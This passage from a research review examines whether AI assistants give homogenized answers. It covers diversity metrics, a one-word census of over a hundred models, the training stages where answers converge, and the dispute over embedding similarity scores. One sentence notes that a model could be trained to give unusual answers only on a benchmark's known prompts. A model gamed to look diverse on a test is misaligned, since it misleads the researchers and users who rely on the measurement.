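The example depends on some choices, such as how much weight to give rare expressions. Van Dam prefers the effective number based on Shannon's entropy, which gives them more weight and is the only version that, in general, cleanly separates diversity within groups from diversity between them. With that version, total diversity rises from 2.77 to 3.60 under the wide mix and between-group diversity still falls from 2 to 1, so nothing important changes.

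The sizes of the countries matter more. If country 1 had nine times as many people as country 2 and every person counted equally, between-group diversity would start at only 1.22, even though the countries still shared no expressions. Losing everything distinctive about country 2 would barely change this measure. Someone who cares about small cultures may prefer to count countries equally, while someone who wants to know what a typical person encounters should count people equally.

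The choice of categories matters most. If a and c expressed the same sentiment in two languages, and b and d expressed another, the countries would have been identical from the start and could not have become more alike.

### Baselines

Lévy-Hartmann could compare France with Poland, or 2004 with 1998, because similar records existed for each. Nobody kept comparable records of how people consoled their friends before AI assistants existed, so researchers have to find another baseline.

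One option is to ask people the same question, which shows how much similarity to expect without the model. Researchers must then choose whether to compare many people's answers with many answers from one model, as Davey and colleagues did, or with one answer from each of many models. Researchers still disagree about the right comparison, particularly for ideas.

Another possible baseline is the text the model learned from. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, by Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, defines generative monoculture as a narrowing of output relative to the available training data. For example, a model might write only positive reviews of a book that had a mixed reception. This baseline works well for book reviews because there are many human reviews of the same book, but there is no similar collection of human answers for most questions people ask an assistant.

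Peter and colleagues use the base model as their baseline. It can answer the same prompts as the finished assistant, so any difference between them must come from post-training. Base models also go off topic, which would make them look more diverse than they are, so the researchers compared only the relevant key terms. They argue that the baseline is conservative because a base model is already a compressed version of a filtered sample of human knowledge, so the narrowing relative to human opinion is probably greater than they measured. That would be true if people drew on the full range of human knowledge when answering, but people asked for the single best climate solution may also repeat a few popular ones.

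None of these baselines shows what users would have read or heard without the assistant. That baseline is the most relevant to the question of cultural loss, but also the hardest to observe. A person who asks an assistant how to word a condolence letter might once have asked an aunt or copied the first template from a web search. If most people would have copied the same template, a comparison with independent human writers overstates how much the assistant has changed.

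### Which questions should count

Film researchers don't have to ask whether a film *should* differ from other films. With assistants the question is unavoidable, because sameness is a fault in some answers and a requirement in others. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight categories and specify for each which differences between two answers would mean something to a user:

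| Category | Example | Differences that count |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Another option |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Another method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another approach |
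| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Another view |

A single diversity score doesn't suit every task. Two solutions to the same arithmetic problem should reach the same answer, but it can be useful for their methods to differ. Two stories with the same plot but different adjectives would score as diverse on a measure of vocabulary, although most readers wouldn't consider them diverse.

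Jain and colleagues tested their categories on 22 people, who judged whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Half of the people saw the definition for the relevant category and half relied on their own judgement. The majority verdicts of the two halves had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions seem to capture what people already mean by a meaningful difference. Three AI models then judged the same pairs using the definitions. Their verdicts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those of people who had seen no definitions, compared with 0.78 for embedding distances and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary.

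The test was small, with only 15 pairs per category, all written by GPT-4o. It left out the mathematical problems because the participants lacked the training to judge them. The AI judges' advantage over embeddings also varied by category. In creative writing, two of the three AI judges matched people's verdicts less well than embedding distances did, and people agreed with one another less than in any other category. The case for replacing embeddings is therefore weakest for stories, a common subject of research on sameness.

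A second experiment tested five models on 344 prompts. General methods for getting more diverse answers, which ignore the type of task, produced about two different answers, on average, to questions with only one correct answer. Instructions tailored to each category of prompt avoided this in the three commercial models and still increased diversity in creative writing and advice. A benchmark that rewarded variety on every prompt would have counted the wrong answers as an improvement.

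Dhingra goes further and treats variation as a property of the task and its purpose rather than of the model. Variation usually counts as a failure when the purpose is factual accuracy or safety, while sameness usually counts as one when the purpose is creativity or the fair representation of different groups. A single question can have several purposes. Everyone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same facts about drug interactions and the same warnings about dangerous doses, but also a range of treatments to consider. A single score for the whole reply would combine the parts that should stay the same with the parts that should vary. Dhingra's framework identifies such conflicts but doesn't include a way to resolve them.

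For cultural diversity, the relevant questions are those that different communities would answer differently and well, which researchers could find by asking people first. If people from different groups differ no more than people from the same group, as was nearly the case for the morals in Wu and Piper's study, an assistant's uniform answers may still reduce variety among individuals, but they erase little difference between the groups. Estève and colleagues draw on the philosopher Sarkar, who argues that the reason for valuing diversity should determine how one measures it. Someone who values diversity as a store of useful ideas might focus on total diversity, while someone who values it out of respect for each community's rights has more reason to look at differences between groups and to count small groups equally.

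### What an adequate study would need

An adequate study would ask people and assistants the same questions in several languages, as Wu and Piper did for stories. The people would have to answer without AI help, and there would have to be many of them, because a researcher with a small sample can easily mistake a rare expression for a lost one. In the example above, three people from country 1 would have a 73% chance of never using expression b. Even in a sample of 100 people, an expression that 1% of the population uses would be missing 37% of the time.

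The questions should come from real use. Infinity-Chat, the collection Jiang and colleagues used, draws on WildChat, a public set of real conversations with ChatGPT. But it contains only open-ended requests, by design, so it can't show what share of all requests are open-ended. The study would need that share, and each assistant's and language's share of use, to weight its results. It should also report the results for each kind of task separately, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

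The survey would also have to be repeated, because companies often replace their models and users move between assistants. A single survey could fall in an unusual period, as Lévy-Hartmann's 1998 figures did because of *Titanic*. Repeated surveys of people, including some who seldom use assistants, would also show whether the groups themselves were becoming more alike, which no test of a model can establish.

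Most of the weights, and the answers that users actually received, are in the companies' private logs. Test accounts are a poor substitute because assistants can adapt to a user's earlier conversations, and a new account has none. An effective number requires only the share of each category, so a company could sort the conversations itself and publish the shares by country, language and kind of request. Researchers then might not need to read anyone's messages. Outsiders would still need to check a sample of the sorting, because a company could choose categories that make its assistant look more diverse than it is.

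## Word choice, and the stage of training at which answers converge

Words are the easiest part of an answer to count, and a program can compare them exactly without an embedding model. Linguists measured vocabulary long before language models existed. But most of their measures describe a single text, and a collection can be repetitive even when every text in it has a rich vocabulary.

### Rich texts that are all the same

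The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "The dog chased the cat" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" are repeated, so a novel will score far below a postcard. To correct for this, researchers can compare samples of equal length, or average the ratio over a short window that moves through the text. Another measure, MTLD, is the average number of words it takes for the ratio to drop to a fixed level. Researchers can also compare the number of different words with the number expected in a text of that length.

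The same ratio works for sequences of two or more words, where it picks up stock phrases that a count of single words would miss. Self-BLEU measures how many of the word sequences in each text also occur in the others. Compression is a cruder test. A program such as gzip stores a repeated passage once and then refers back to it, so repetitive text shrinks more than varied text.

Suppose an assistant gives a thousand users the same sentence, "Under pale lanterns, Elara whispered forgotten names to restless tides." None of its ten words repeats, so each copy's ratio of different words to total words is 1, the maximum. Suppose a thousand people each write a plainer ten-word sentence with only seven different words, such as "The baker fed the dog and the dog loved her." Four of those seven words are the same for everyone, and the other three appear in nobody else's sentence. Together, the human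 sentences contain 3,004 different words out of 10,000, while the assistant's contain ten.

| | Average ratio of one text | Ratio of all 1,000 together |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's sentences | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| People's sentences | 0.7 | 0.30 |

Anyone who scored the sentences one at a time would rate the assistant's vocabulary higher. The repetition shows up only when someone pools the texts or compares them. The name in the example is one that models really use. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models habitually use Elara and that other models habitually use Elias. Someone who reads only one story has no reason to find either name odd.

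Measured diversity also depends on which texts a researcher pools. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguish many answers to one request from single answers to many different requests. A model might tell the same joke about coffee every time someone asks for one, which only the first comparison shows, or it might open stories on every subject with the same phrase, which only the second shows.

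Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, pooled answers to different requests. They gave six small open models 10,000 items for each of five tasks and compared the results with human texts, using equal-sized random samples of words and word sequences to correct for length. In story continuation, people's texts were more diverse than every model's in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. In everyday dialogue, the models had a more varied vocabulary than the people, but the human dialogues were scripted for learners of English, which made them an easy standard to exceed.

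The most informative results are for sentence structure in stories. More than 99% of the structures the models used fell within the human range, but the models' range covered only 35% to 75% of what people wrote. Telling the models to be as creative as possible made little difference.

Guo and colleagues also found that diversity of vocabulary was a poor guide to other kinds of diversity. Its correlation with diversity of meaning was −0.14 across models and tasks, and post-training raised the first while lowering the second. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports a more extreme case in one line of OLMo 3, an open model family. A score for distinct word sequences in stories rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished one, while an embedding-based score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Base models tend to repeat themselves at the low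 level of randomness used here, which may account for part of the rise. Both scores compared sixteen stories written for the same prompt, so comparing texts with each other is necessary but may not be enough if the comparison only counts words.

### The one-word census

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided this problem by asking for one-word answers, which leave no room for differences in phrasing. It put 96 prompts to 105 models from more than twenty developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. All but one of the prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and the exception was "Pick a word." Each model got each prompt eight times, always in a new conversation, which produced almost 80,000 valid answers. A program merged plurals and variant spellings, then checked whether the answers matched exactly.

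"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% of those for tools. "Rose" and "carrot" each made up 92% of the answers in their categories. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and for the median prompt the top answer made up 58%. The models varied most when asked for a virtue, where "honesty" led with 23%. When they could pick any word in the English language, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

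Parikh ruled out several simple explanations. The models were not just repeating the most common word, because "potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot" but made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers. The one-word limit did not explain the result either, since "oak" was still 95% of the tree answers when the models could answer at any length. The limit did change the most common painter, from Vincent van Gogh to Picasso. Obscure models did not drive the result. Answers from the 87 models from major developers were slightly more alike than those of the full panel, and these models chose "serendipity" 49% of the time, against 28% for the rest.

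Parikh also gave each model a score for how unusual its answers were among those of the other 104 models. The score for a single answer is its surprisal, measured in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the number of answers they gave in total, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 to n keeps an answer that no other model gave from scoring infinity. Each extra bit means that an answer is half as likely. Suppose the other models give 832 answers naming eight kinds of tree, and 790 of the answers are "oak" and three are "maple". A model that says "oak" scores −log₂(791/840), or about 0.1 bits, and one that says "maple" scores −log₂(4/840), or about 7.7 bits. A tree that no other model named would score about 9.7 bits.

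A model's overall score is the average across all its answers. The scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. A high score does not mean the answers were good. About a third of Phi-4's answers were unique to it, and when Parikh checked a sample of these by hand, roughly a third were invalid, such as "barometer" as a type of weather. Some models gave the same unusual answer consistently. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese all eight times, while most models said cheddar.

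When models avoid the most common answer, they usually agree on the second most common. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments that were not ketchup, and Tesla 95% of the inventors who were not Edison. In an earlier round with 44 models, asking for an *unusual* fruit raised the number of different fruits only from 4 to 12, and durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. Someone who consults three assistants for a range of views is, in Parikh's words, "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution".

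It is less clear whether the newest models are more alike than older ones. Answers became more conventional, as shown by falling scores, from one release to the next in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, but scores rose for several recent Claude models. When Parikh compared models of similar size, there was no significant trend across the six largest families.

### People's first answers

To compare the models with people, Parikh used published norms in which American undergraduates listed members of a category, and took the first item each student gave. For trees, 31% of the students gave oak first. In 18 of the 20 categories that matched, the models' top answer was more dominant than the students'. On average, the top answer made up 36% of the students' answers and 69% of the models'. The models also rarely gave some answers that were common among students. Orange was the first fruit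 for 14% of the students, but it was only 3 of the models' 828 fruit answers.

Each student answered once while each model answered eight times, so a model's repetitions could exaggerate how alike the models' answers are. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students, so repetition by individual models does not fully explain the convergence.

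The clearest exception was countries. The United States was the first country for 66% of the students, who were naming their own. The models named it twice in 820 answers. They spread across Japan, France, Canada and others, and the most popular had only 31%. (The remaining category, occupations, was almost a tie.)

Within one group, the models' answers here are more varied than the students'. But a student's answer of "the United States" also reflects where the student lives. If people elsewhere favour their own countries too, as seems likely, answers would differ sharply between Egypt, Norway and Brazil. An assistant that offers everyone the same mix of Japan, France and Canada would then increase variety within each country but remove the differences between countries, like the wide mix of consoling expressions in the earlier example. The census cannot confirm this, because the norms cover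 only Americans and the models were given no information about who was asking.

The human comparison has other weaknesses. The norms date from around 2004 and come from students at American universities, who are a narrow group. Parikh expects a broader population would have given more varied answers, which would make the gap larger. The tasks also differed, since the students wrote lists and the models gave one word. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a great deal. Diamond made up 30% of the models' answers to "a gemstone" and 88% to "a precious stone". Parikh reran the six categories where the wording differed from the norms, using the norms' phrases, but only on 44 models.

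All of the prompts were in English, so the study doesn't show whether a model that names an oak in English would name an oak or a banyan in Hindi. Similar answers also don't threaten a tradition when assistants merely name a hammer as an example of a tool, but a narrow choice of poets, philosophers or musical genres might matter more.

### Where in training the answers converge

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can look for the stage at which the answers converge. Parikh put the 96 prompts to three such series. In each, the developers first trained the base model on example answers. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. The table shows the surprisal scores in bits. A lower score means the answers are closer to those of the 105 models.

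| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 5.82 | 8.69 |
| After example answers | 2.44 | 3.74 | 5.62 |
| After preference training | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 3.26 | 5.92 |

The largest change in every series came from training on example answers. OLMo 3.1 32B fell by more than 3 bits at that stage and by only 0.3 bits in the next two. Tülu 3 moved slightly away from the other models after the first stage.

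These figures overstate the effect of the example answers. Base models often don't answer the question, so part of the drop comes from learning to name a tree when someone asks for one. To separate learning to answer from a change in preference, Parikh looked at the probabilities the models assigned to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, when chance would give 17%. For OLMo 3.1 32B the figure was 68% both before and after training on example answers. The preference grew stronger, though, as the favourite's share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%.

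"Serendipity", by contrast, was never picked by the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B in 199 attempts. After training on the example answers, the model picked it more often than any other word, at 14%, and later training reduced this to 2%. Parikh found the word in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples. In some of those, the model learned to use imaginary software tools, and a tool that supplied random words returned "serendipity" more often than any other. These examples may explain the preference, but nobody has yet retrained the model without them.

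Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar sequence when they asked models for random choices, such as a digit or the roll of a die. They worded each request in 100 ways, from a playful drum roll to a formal calculation. In the base models, the answers depended heavily on the wording, with one version producing mostly sevens and another mostly ones. After training on example answers, nearly every wording produced the same distribution, which closely matched one already in the base model. Preference training then concentrated the answers further on the most common choices in that distribution. The researchers compare this to a crystal forming around a seed. The pattern was weaker when the models had 500 numbers to choose from.

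The loss of sensitivity to wording may matter more for culture than the favourite digit. A base model responds to small signs of who is writing and in what style, and a finished assistant seems to respond to them less. Samanta and colleagues didn't test whether this also holds for differences in how communities ask questions. If it does, assistants would give similar answers to people whom a base model would have answered differently.

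Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to change a model's preferences directly. They trained a base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which used the topics or images they planned to test. The model still favoured particular metaphors, such as time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph and doubt as a shadow. When the researchers added one example of a metaphor the model already favoured, that metaphor's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. An example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect until they included five to seven copies of it.

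The researchers also got the favourites without further training. They began the text with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, and had the base model of Llama 3.1 continue a metaphor about time. It compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Without that opening, its images were more varied and included a rubber band and a worm.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that training on example answers reveals and amplifies convergence but rarely introduces it, so more varied examples might not solve the problem. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They changed a handful of about a thousand examples, whereas developers choose millions, and a model that doesn't pick up one unusual image might still be changed by a training set full of them. Base models may also have been trained on plenty of text written by assistants, since the web now contains so much of it.

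### The case against preference training

For several years, most researchers thought answers lost their variety during preference training. The main evidence was a 2023 experiment by Kirk and colleagues, who trained a model on human summaries of Reddit posts and then trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The second version's summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and meaning, though a measure of how much they contradicted one another showed no such drop. Summaries of different posts became only slightly more alike. The same measures showed no meaningful difference on general requests, possibly because they suit short texts better.

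Kirk and colleagues compared models after preference training with models trained only on example answers, not with the base model. Their experiment therefore shows that preference training can reduce diversity further, but not how much training on example answers had already reduced it.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) did include the base model. Liu asked each version of a model the same factual questions ten times and counted the questions for which all ten responses gave essentially the same answer. The share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after preference training, and Liu concludes that preference training drives the collapse. In the Tülu 3 series, the final figure was only 0.5%. This measure registers only a complete collapse. A model that went from ten different answers to two would still score 0%, so the measure could miss a large loss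 of variety during training on example answers.

The most useful comparison is in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, because it follows different training recipes from the same base model. One version of OLMo 3 learned from example answers written by just two other models. It lost 62% of its diversity of meaning at that stage and almost none afterwards. Another version learned from a broader mix of examples. It lost 38% at that stage and a further 23% in preference training. Both ended with a little over a third of the base model's diversity. So the stage at which diversity disappears seems to depend on the data, and researchers who study different models can reach different conclusions without either being wrong. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the second version started from a copy of the first that had already learned from the narrower examples.)

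Some versions skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. On average they kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. It preferred the fully trained versions' stories more than 97% of the time. Developers who train less to keep the variety therefore give up something users probably value.

Convergence to this degree is not inevitable. Two DeepSeek releases built on the same base model scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in Parikh's census. The more conventional one gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and the other did so in 7. Settings at the time of use also have an effect. Of 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning first, 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned.

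### Why training favours the usual answer

There is a plausible reason for preference training to narrow answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the people who rate answers prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. They model the reward for an answer as its true quality, r, plus a bonus of α times the logarithm of its probability in the base model. Preference training usually also includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving too far from the original model. The best a model can then do is to give each answer a probability proportional to

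(base probability)^γ × e^(r/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have any taste for the familiar, γ is greater than 1. Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ = 3, we can find the trained model's shares by cubing these and rescaling the results to total 100%. The trained model would tell the jokes 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

To test the idea, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more predictable answer in each pair more helpful, and α was about 0.6. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because clear writing is both easier to predict and more helpful, and two equally correct answers may not be equally clear.

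The formula also shows that answers can narrow without any bias towards the familiar. The term e^(r/β) turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about seven. A slight majority preference can therefore become nearly the only answer given. When Kirk and colleagues increased β to try to preserve diversity, diversity fell.

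None of this explains the variety lost in training on example answers, which involves no ratings. Copying a narrow set of authors is one likely cause, as in the version of OLMo 3 with two teachers. Chance may also play a part. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained thousands of small models on samples from an artificial language, and found that their output could be less or more varied than the language itself, depending on the amount of data and on what the model tended to produce at the start.

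Whatever the cause, the model can still produce the rarer answers. *Sample What You Say* (2026) discusses evidence that finished models can describe a distribution correctly in one reply, yet keep giving a single answer when asked to sample from it. *Verbalized Sampling* uses this by asking a model for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, but it only helps users who know to prompt this way.

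### Training for variety

Several groups have tried to build variety into training. The simplest approach is to choose more varied examples. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared training on puzzle solutions written by twelve models with training on the same number written by one. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on solutions from twelve models could solve a wider range of problems. Choosing solutions that used different approaches helped even when a single model had written them all. The study covered only reasoning tasks, where developers have an obvious reason to want variety because a model that knows several methods is more likely to find one that works.

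Liu describes three other methods, which change what preference training rewards. H-DPO adds a bonus for spreading probability over more answers. DivPO selects training pairs in which the preferred answer is both good and rare. SPL changes the penalty for moving away from the original model, so that developers can control its effect on diversity separately. Liu did not test whether any of them reduces the share of questions that get only one answer, and calls such a test the most direct next step.

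*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to training. It reports that summaries were 16.7% more diverse than with the ordinary method for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and 6.2% more diverse for one with 7 billion. The gains for two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, were 18.3% and 14.4%. In both families the larger model gained less. Commercial assistants are generally much larger, so it is uncertain how much they would benefit.

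Public evidence doesn't show how far the major developers use such methods in the assistants they sell. Parikh suggests repeating the census with every release, which would reveal a change in either direction. However, a developer could train a model to give unusual answers to only those 96 prompts.

These methods also reward variety among a model's answers regardless of who receives them. A model that learned to name maples, pines and banyans as often as oaks would do very well on Parikh's score, even if it gave users in Mumbai and Oslo the same mix of trees.

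## Ideas, and the dispute over similarity scores

The sentences "Time is a river that never turns back" and "Our hours drain steadily towards the sea" share no words, but most readers would say they express the same idea. A program that looks for matching words would miss this, so researchers who want to compare ideas tend to use embedding models. Much of the evidence that assistants converge on the same ideas consists of embedding scores, and since September 2026 researchers have openly disagreed about how much those scores show.

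### How a similarity score works

An embedding model converts every text into a list of the same length, often several hundred numbers. Developers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so that these pairs get similar lists and unrelated texts get different ones. A person cannot read a meaning such as "mentions water" from any individual number, and only comparisons between lists are informative.

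The usual comparison is cosine similarity. One multiplies the first number in list a by the first number in list b, does the same for every other position, and adds up the results. Dividing by the size of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) keeps the score between −1 and 1:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each list has a size of 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products cancel out and the similarity is 0. The score depends only on the angle between the lists when they are drawn as arrows. Cosine distance, a measure of difference, is 1 minus the similarity.

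Similarity scores depend on the embedding model used to calculate them. When Davey and colleagues put the same human answers through a second embedding model, the average similarity rose from 0.657 to 0.727. A score of 0.7 is therefore informative only when compared with other scores from the same embedding model, preferably for the same kind of text.

### The Artificial Hivemind

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4. It classed 26,070 as open-ended. Of these, 58% asked for creative content and 15% for ideas, with some overlap.

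The researchers chose 100 of the open-ended requests and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, at settings that allow plenty of randomness. For each model and request, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Some answers overlapped word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two versions of Qwen gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This match is less surprising because both models come from the same developer.

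The best-known example is the metaphor for time. Jiang and colleagues reduced each answer's embedding to two numbers and plotted the answers as dots, which formed a large cloud about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Many people who cite the study refer to this plot.

The study also suggests one way that training could cause such convergence. Twenty-five people rated each of several hundred answers, and the researchers compared these ratings with the scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The scores matched the ratings less well for answers that people considered about equally good. A model trained on such scores could learn to favour one of several answers that people like equally.

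### A stricter comparison

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the study, partly with answers that Jiang's team had shared. Jiang and colleagues had given one point of reference for their scores: two answers picked at random from the whole pool usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. Compared with that, 0.8 looks extreme. The reanalysis found a median of 0.11 for pairs of answers to different requests, and only about one such pair in 2,000 scored above 0.8.

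But these pairs set a very low standard. One might pair a blurb for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two people answering the same request would also score far above 0.11, simply because they were writing about the same subject.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore asked how alike two answers to the *same* request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways. For 50 requests, a program grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers compared answers from different groups. For 15 requests, an AI model (Claude Fable 5) read 100 answers to each and assigned every answer to one core idea, without using embeddings. The median similarity was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Many pairs passed the thresholds that Jiang and colleagues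 had used:

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different groups, by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by AI label | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs in the original study | 81% | 61% |

(The last row comes from a run with min-p, a way of choosing words that is meant to increase variety. The original study's figures for ordinary settings are at least as high.)

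So a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well the score predicts a shared idea. Given one pair of answers that shares an idea and one that doesn't, the first pair has the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Pairs in the original study still score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. This shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people would. Many of the original pairs share an idea, and these tend to score higher. Pairs of human answers would also score above 0.8 more often than pairs with different ideas, as long as some people had the same idea.

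The benchmark could also be too strict. All the answers came from models, which may share a style that makes different ideas look alike. If so, the stricter comparison understates how much the models converge. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing to the similarity of answers on different subjects, but they could not check this for answers on the same subject.

They raised a similar objection to another of the original results. Jiang and colleagues had pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, picked out the 50 most alike, and found that these came from about eight models on average. The figure would be one if every model had its own distinctive answers, and about 22, the same as for a random 50, if the models were completely interchangeable. Nobody knows what it would be for 25 different people who each answered 50 times.

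### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the claim that the metaphors form two clusters. They collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Reducing each metaphor's embedding to two numbers, as the original plot did, kept only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Clustering programs that used more of the information always found more than two groups.

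Reading the metaphors was a more direct test. Claude Fable 5 recorded what time was compared to in each new answer and in 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study. A separate run of the model, given only the text, checked 100 answers from each set. Its main label matched the first run's for all 100 of the new answers and 96 of the old ones.

| Answers | River | Next most common | Weaver | Effective number |
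|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 new answers | 80.5% | Sculptor, 18.4% | 13.6% | 6.2 |
| The 617 of these with one metaphor | 85.1% | Pickpocket, 5.2% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 2,150 answers from the original study | 90.2% | Thief, 4.5% | 3.3% | 7.1 |

(In the first and last rows, an answer that offered several metaphors counts under each of its images.)

The answers formed one large cluster around the river and a long tail of rarer images, with no sizeable second cluster. They were therefore more alike than the original picture suggested. Among answers with a single metaphor, the effective number is below the 2 that equal clusters of rivers and weavers would give. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute the concentration, but they argue that the models already produce alternatives without special instructions, so it may be possible to bring these out without new training.

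However, many of the rarer images come from a few models that list several metaphors instead of giving one. Of the 37 images in the new answers, 26 appeared only in such lists, all of which came from five of the 15 models. In the original data, one model that brainstormed at length raised the effective number from about 2 to 7. When asked for a metaphor, the other models nearly always give a river.

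Time is also an extreme example. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the main idea in 100 answers on each of twelve topics. The most common idea made up 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 24% of those about food and 23% of those about nature. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.6 for change and time to 4.9 for nature, so judging assistants by their metaphors for nature would give much less cause for alarm.

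### More alike than people?

Neither study asked people for metaphors, so neither shows whether 80% is higher than the human rate. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and if four out of five people did so when asked, the models would be reflecting a human habit. In Parikh's census, models' one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, were more concentrated than students' answers, but the same may not be true of metaphors.

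Collecting human answers has become difficult because many people who take paid online surveys have an assistant write their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, suspected that AI had written most of them, and left them out. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy, recording keystrokes and pasted text to find answers that an AI had probably helped to write. The share of participants who gave such answers ranged from under 10% on one recruitment platform, Prolific, to over 80% on another, Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

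These figures come from groups of about 50 people in the summer of 2025, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions. They detected no AI use among the Prolific participants they had asked not to use it, but disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse data. A careful study could probably still collect genuine answers, at least for now. Any undetected AI answers would make the people look more alike, and so make the gap between people and models look smaller than it is.

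Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did compare models with people, giving three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited on Prolific. In the first, respondents list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of trousers. In the second, they are given a starting word and produce a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the third, they name ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The main comparison used only seven models, each from a different developer, so that similarities between models from the same developer would not inflate the result. The table shows the average cosine distance between different respondents' answers, where a higher number means more variety.

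| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models did about as well as people on individual originality, and slightly better on two of the tests. A user who saw one model's list would have no reason to think it unoriginal, and would notice the similarity only by comparing lists.

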